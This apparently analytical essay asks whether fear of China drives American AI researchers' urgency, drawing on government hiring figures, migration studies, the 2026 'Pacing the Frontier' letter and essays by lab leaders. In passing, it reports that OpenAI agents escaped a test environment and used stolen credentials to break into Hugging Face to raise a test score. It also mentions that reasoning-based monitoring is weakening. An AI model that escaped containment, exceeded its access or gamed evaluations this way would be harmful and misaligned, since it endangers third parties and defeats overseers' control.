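If fear of China were drawing AI researchers into state service, some of them should have joined CAISI. In March 2026, CAISI's focus areas included tracking "strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI" (NIST, 2026), and it advertised for people to do that work. The duties listed in NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* included evaluating American and foreign models, and the agency invoked special hiring powers because of a "severe shortage of candidates". That phrase is a legal ground for skipping the usual federal hiring process and refers to whole occupations, so it doesn't show that nobody wanted this particular post.

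By the end of September 2026, nobody could join the center through the ordinary route. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the center's new name, lists six teams, none of them hiring. Applicants must also be American citizens. The page doesn't give the number of applicants, so it can't show whether interest rose after R1 or after Kimi K3.

Money explains part of this. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times that amount and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that recruiting was hard because the experts CAISI needed could easily earn more in the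 private sector.

At the same hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte said CAISI would eventually need about $100 million a year. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 only days before, but he cited an American failure to show the urgency. OpenAI had disclosed that it had lost control of its agents, which had then attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

In February 2025, a month after R1's release, the administration also planned to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, mainly recent hires, Fortune (2025) reported. The administration did not carry out the plan in full, but news of it would have given a young researcher thinking of joining that month a good reason to stay at a company, however worried they were about China.

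The clearest individual case of an AI researcher willing to join the government is Collin Burns, who had most recently worked at Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired him to run CAISI and removed him within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve but said the department had decided to go another way. Any count of AI researchers in government would leave him out. His case shows that low numbers can reflect the government's choices as well as the researchers', though it doesn't show that fear of China motivated him.

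His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Fall had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, according to MeriTalk, so his departure is weak evidence about researchers at AI companies. The director of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November CAISI still had no permanent head, and other staff had left (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

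### The Tech Force and other programs

The US Tech Force, a scheme to bring technologists into federal agencies, has published the best numbers. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, launched it in December 2025 and aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* notes that earlier schemes were much smaller.

| Date | Scheme | Number |
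|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to 2024 | AI Talent Surge | About 250 hires |
| 2024 | US Digital Corps | 70 fellows |
| January 2026 | Tech Force | Over 35,000 expressions of interest |
| March 2026 | Tech Force | Just under 10,000 applications |

Ten people applied for each place, which is a healthy response, but applicants numbered less than a third of those who had said they were interested, according to Federal News Network (2026). Surveys in which AI professionals say they would consider defense work may therefore overstate how many would apply. FedScoop reported that the first recruits started in May, about two months later than first planned.

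None of these figures shows why people applied. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000, which are good for people early in their careers. Recruits may also keep their company shares. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, promoted the scheme partly as preparation for a private-sector job, according to Nextgov's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). Agencies wanted software developers and data scientists as well as AI specialists, and work such as modernising a benefits system isn't part of a race with China. The Tech Force didn't exist before R1, so there are no earlier applications to compare with these.

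The federal government lost more than 300,000 employees in 2025, about 300 for every place in the Tech Force. With losses that large, applications motivated by patriotism could have risen without a visible effect on the federal headcount.

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer, as part-time lieutenant colonels in a unit called Detachment 201. They could serve without giving up their careers in the industry. Their service tells us very little about ordinary engineers, because there were only four of them, all senior, and their companies had an interest in military customers.

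In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department's national laboratories work on AI for science. His order compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. A year earlier, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had asked for a program modeled on that project. The order is evidence of how the White House saw the work. We would need monthly data on job applications to the laboratories, ideally with the applicants' reasons, to learn whether scientists saw it the same way.

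### Refusing military work

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their own companies to hold to the same limits. They worked for Anthropic's direct competitors and could have treated its dispute with the government as an opportunity.

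The letter followed the Pentagon's demands, not a new estimate of China's position. These employees objected to particular uses of their work even though China appeared to be a close rival. They may still have worried about China, since a person can refuse to build autonomous weapons and also want America to stay ahead, as Amodei did.

Signing a letter is also easier than resigning. People who were content with military work had no letter of their own to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show how common the objection was. The change since 2018 may be larger among employers than among staff. Google gave way to its employees over Maven, but by the time of the 2026 letter it had removed the pledge that came out of that dispute.

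### Movement between the United States and China

Researchers can also respond to the rivalry by changing countries. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and who, in 2019, worked at American institutions and published at NeurIPS. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three had gone to other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

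This looks like a strong result for the United States, and Sheehan found it surprising. Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the country for doctorates stayed long term. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval around 87% runs from roughly 79% to 92%, so there is no clear sign of a change.

Sheehan and Zhuang's data cover only two points in time, six years apart, so they can't show any effect of DeepSeek. A researcher who left in 2020 counts the same as one who left the week after R1's release. The ten who left are too few to divide by year, even if the dates were public. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, returned to China in 2023, when American models were well ahead.

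The people who left, or thought about leaving, had many other reasons. Chinese students had faced visa delays since 2018. Prosecutors had accused several Chinese researchers of crimes, in cases that often collapsed, and customs officers had searched others' phones and computers. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the American government. The pandemic also made travel difficult for three years.

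Stanford's figures on arrivals look much worse. According to Rogelberg, the number of AI scholars moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and the latest count, and by 80% in the last year alone. If both percentages refer to yearly arrivals, for every 100 scholars who came in 2017, about 55 came the year before the latest count and 11 in the latest, so about half of the decline happened in the last year.

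This is compatible with the Carnegie result, because people who already have jobs and homes in America may stay while fewer new people come. More researchers were still entering the country than leaving it.

The fall was steepest at about the time of the DeepSeek shock, but that was also when the administration tightened visa rules and began revoking the visas of Chinese students with ties to their government. The count also covers scholars from every country, so it doesn't distinguish a Chinese graduate who prefers Beijing from a German who gives up on an American visa.

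Chinese researchers had also begun to stay in China well before R1. Chinese institutions' share of the leading researchers at NeurIPS rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Rogelberg also cites a Hoover Institution study, which found that nearly all the researchers behind DeepSeek's five main papers had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

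A smaller gap between China and the US lets Chinese AI researchers do leading work without emigrating. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance said in Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." News that China has caught up could therefore draw more researchers there, even if nobody on either side became more afraid.

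Nikkei Asia also spoke to a Chinese student at the University of Florida whose research on sensors has military applications. The student was deciding whether to seek permanent residency and work for an American defense company, and was worried because "the atmosphere toward China has become tense". If the student takes that job, migration and defense hiring figures will include one more researcher, but they won't record that the rivalry had been a reason to hesitate.

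## The employees' calls to slow down in 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage measure showed the smallest gap it had recorded between American and Chinese AI. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of American AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to help prepare ways of going slower. If urgency simply tracked the gap, this news should have made them want to go faster. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment among researchers, but other alarming news arrived in the same weeks.

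| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a global pause |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Bloomberg Intelligence reports a 6% gap; K3 does badly on British and American cyber tests |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |

### The letter and its signatories

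The newsletter writer thezvi reprinted the employees' open letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*. The signatories wrote that the leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

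The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the day it came out, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Most named signatories with a job title were researchers or engineers, but recruiters and salespeople signed too. The count reached 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison.

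Most employees did not sign. thezvi reproduced an outside estimate that compared signatures on the evening of 28 July with staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google staff figure appears to cover only DeepMind, its AI laboratory, but some signatories worked elsewhere at Google, so the true share of DeepMind staff who signed was probably lower. Overall, about 4% signed. Some of the other 96% had presumably not seen the letter or disliked signing things, so they can't all be counted as wanting to race. Nobody circulated a rival letter calling for more speed, so there is no way to compare the sizes of the two camps.

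OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees of the two companies therefore risked much less by signing than the Google staff who had protested against Project Maven. The signatures from Meta are better evidence of independence. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, but 62 of his employees had signed.

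### What the comments say about China

Seventy signatories added public comments. The table counts how many raised each subject, and one comment can appear in several rows.

| Subject | Comments out of 70 |
|---|---|
| International cooperation | At least 14 |
| AI doing AI research | At least 13 |
| A race, or racing | 13 |
| China, by name | 3 |
| The Hugging Face break-in | 1 |
| Kimi K3, or the size of the gap | 0 |

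All 13 people who wrote about a race described it as a danger. Five included countries among the racers, three wrote only about companies, and the other five didn't say who was racing. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophe more likely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that in an international race to the bottom "it is likely that no nation will win".

Two of the three who named China saw it as a possible partner. Michael Thiessen, a Google engineer, wrote that China had shown a desire to work together on safety. Jeff Klingner, also of Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in each country saw that people in the other wanted to slow down too. The third, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, considered an arms race with China a much bigger threat than competition between American companies. But he feared the risks both sides would take, and did not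 mention losing.

Only Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that the United States should keep its edge and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. He still signed, on the condition that any slowdown be international and enforceable. Christian Ryan of Anthropic came fairly close to this worry when he called an American-backed effort "existential" for the liberties of the free world.

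Signatories are unlikely to praise racing in comments on a letter about slowing down, and the 70 who commented are only 6% of the total. Kimi K3 could also have influenced some people even though no commenter mentioned it. Only one commenter, Walker Smith of Meta, mentioned the Hugging Face break-in, which journalists widely treated as the letter's trigger.

### Other reasons for the timing

Five days after Moonshot's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet. They had then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems so they could score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The incident gave employees a reason unrelated to China to want more time.

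The automation of AI research gave the employees another reason to call for a slowdown, and it had been building for longer. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Anthropic's models, wrote that the models did more of the work every month. His colleague Alex Cloud had stopped writing code. In June, six weeks before K3, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code and called for a coordinated pause mechanism. Organisers also had to agree on wording with at least one company and collect more than a thousand signatures, which probably took longer than the 12 days after K3's announcement.

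So K3 can't have started the movement. It might have made some people more eager to sign, which would be the reversal pattern, in which a closing gap raises support for an agreement. It might equally have put off people who didn't want to slow down with China so close, and a list of signatures wouldn't include them. News of a closing gap did not stop about a thousand employees from signing the letter to ask for the means to slow down, though several other things were happening at the same time.

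How much they were asking for also matters. thezvi thought the word "pace" and the absence of an immediate demand had attracted people who would never have signed a call to stop. The comments support this. Carroll thought the world might soon need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban, whereas Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't yet consider the pace dangerous. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and wrote that it might never be needed. Hadfield and Song could have been as keen as ever on current American progress while wanting a way to slow down later.

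### Whether the letter confirms the threat motive

One could read the letter as proof that fear of rivals drives AI development. The signatories wanted coordination because they believed nobody would slow down alone, which implies that rivals were making them and their employers go faster than they wanted. Axios compared this to a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff table in *Against racing to AGI* has the same structure, and a person who accepted those payoffs would both keep racing and sign the letter.

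This reading has some support. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop", and people who feared only their own technology might have demanded that. But people can refuse to stop alone without fearing a rival's victory. An OpenAI engineer may fear a dangerous system whoever builds it, and think that if her company stopped, Anthropic would build the same system a few months later, so stopping would achieve nothing. Only Moore and perhaps Ryan wrote anything that suggests fear of a rival's victory.

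The rival also doesn't have to be Chinese. The letter mentions companies before countries, and several signatories wrote about commercial pressure. Even if they had China in mind, those payoffs don't depend on the size of the lead, so the letter is compatible with urgency that stays the same as the lead changes.

### Pachocki, Coxon and Amodei in September

On 6 September Pachocki published the essay *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd to him, given the stakes. He also reported that OpenAI's main method of monitoring, reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, was becoming less reliable.

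He nevertheless thought the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly was to build defences against other AI systems. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published a critical summary of the essay, *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us". Its author called this reasoning a standard arms-race argument that undercut the call to slow down. The criticism is fair, and it shows that someone can sign *Pacing the Frontier* and still favour speed because of a threat, though in this case the threat is other AI.

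Two days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also signed in July, announced he was leaving. He said OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. The parts of his statement that Axios quoted do not mention China. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. But Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed. Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, so Coxon's sincerity is hard to doubt, but his resignation is evidence of only one researcher's views.

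Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), came out that weekend. He had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. The essay gives two reasons for changing his mind, neither of which concerns a change in China's position. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

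He proposed three steps to pace AI progress without halting training. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

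### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and wrote that a coordinated strategy could provide time without giving up America's lead. He also argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) reports that he acknowledged that the American lead constrains any pacing within democratic countries. The time available at the second step therefore depends on the size of the lead.

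A simple calculation assumes that America is 8 months ahead, as CAISI estimated in May, and that both countries normally progress at the same steady rate. "Time gained" is how much later than planned American models reach the level at which China catches up with them.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Months until China draws level | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Normal | 8 | 8 months |
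| Half | Normal | 16 | 8 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 32 | 16 months |
| Half | Half | Never | No limit |

If China doesn't slow down, America can gain at most 8 months, whether it stops or only slows. Gaining all 8 would use up its whole lead, which Amodei does not want. His year or two is therefore impossible unless China also slows, either by agreement or because it has fewer chips and fewer American models to copy. That is why an essay about slowing down also calls for controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and for measures against model theft and distillation. Anthropic had argued earlier in the year that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei still has that aim.

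The third row may be closer to reality than the second, because a follower that relies on copying slows down when the leader does. But a 3-month lead would give only 3 months in the second row and 6 in the third. Anyone who reasons as Amodei does should want a wide lead before slowing down, which is the opposite of the reversal pattern. His call came two months after K3 had made the lead look narrow, so his fear of the technology must have outweighed his reason to wait for a wider lead.

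### The China objection and the replies to it

The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by The Next Web, asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead in AI.

Signatories can reply that they asked for an international effort, so Catalini is asking about a plan they hadn't proposed. That is true of the letter, but it does little to answer the question when applied to Amodei's second step, which would begin without China.

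The blogger Scott Alexander had given a different reply in 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, worth a lead of one to two years. The safety bills then under discussion mostly required companies to test their models and disclose their safety policies, which he thought would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training. At worst, the tenfold advantage would become about 9.8-fold. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, then:

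share of the lead that remains = log 9.8 ÷ log 10 ≈ 99.1%

America would lose three to six days. By the same formula, selling China enough advanced chips to cut America's advantage to twofold would leave only 30% of the lead, or about four to seven months. Alexander found it odd that some people who opposed safety rules because of China also supported those sales, and he gave David Sacks as an example.

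Alexander's argument works well for Amodei's first step, since a few evaluators in each company would cause little delay, but not for a deliberate slowdown lasting months. He conceded that fear of China would be a relevant objection to rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially, particularly once China had solved its chip shortage, which he expected in the 2030s.

Others argue that the lead over China is wide enough to give up some of it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought pacing need not end Western dominance because China was too far behind. In *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, posted on LessWrong on 9 November, Abu Baker (2026) proposed a slowdown of about a month, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could arrange among themselves. A commenter replied with the latest Epoch score for a Chinese model, which was 162 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released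 on 23 October. An American model had first passed that score on 23 April, six months earlier, so by that measure a month's pause would use up a sixth of the lead.

Abu Baker's argument is the simplest form of tracking, in which a wider gap reduces the pressure for speed. If other supporters of slowing down worry more when the gap is narrow, new estimates will push them and those who share Abu Baker's view in opposite directions. The number of signatures could then stay the same even if many people changed their minds.

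Bauschard (2026) makes a more basic reply in *The Race to What?*, questioning the value of the lead. He agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. As in the disagreement between Abiri and Sacks, the answer depends largely on whether AI will soon improve itself.

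### Reactions in China

The Huxiu writer saw the proposals as an "asymmetric brake". He argued that a country that is behind can never catch up if it slows down, and that international audits and standards would turn the existing ranking of companies into law. He wanted China to keep to its own pace and make safety one of its technical strengths. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto.

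Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a more personal blog post on 13 September, which spread widely. He writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips, and he expected AI to do this as well as he could within a year. He believed that if he stopped, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He said he had chosen DeepSeek and stayed because it gives its models away. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

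This states a threat-based motivation more clearly than any of the 70 American comments. The adversary is a company, though, and Liu works for a private firm. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reported that Chinese readers' comments were overwhelmingly supportive, and linked Liu's hostility to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system. The post suggests that American warnings about China can give Chinese engineers a reason to hurry, though one viral post can't show what most Chinese researchers think.

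Chinese and American researchers may also disagree about what they would be slowing down. Qian found in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that more Chinese scientists now see self-improving AI as a route to AGI, but they expect it to need experience of the physical world. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to AGI, which weakens the argument that Beijing has no such goal. An agreement on "automated AI research" might not cover Chinese work that its developers describe in other terms.

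### The two governments

In July, Beijing showed no sign of wanting to slow down, according to Hajdari (2026) in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. On 17 July, the day after K3's announcement, President Xi Jinping presented a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. But China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and taken part in safety talks with Washington, so Thiessen's hope of cooperation had some basis.

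Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay came out, although he had been saying for months that America was far ahead. By Abu Baker's reasoning, a president who believed this would have room for a short pause. Axios reported that after Trump met Xi later in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The incident channel might help if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But it would not let either government check how fast the other was training its models, and any agreement on pace would require such checks.
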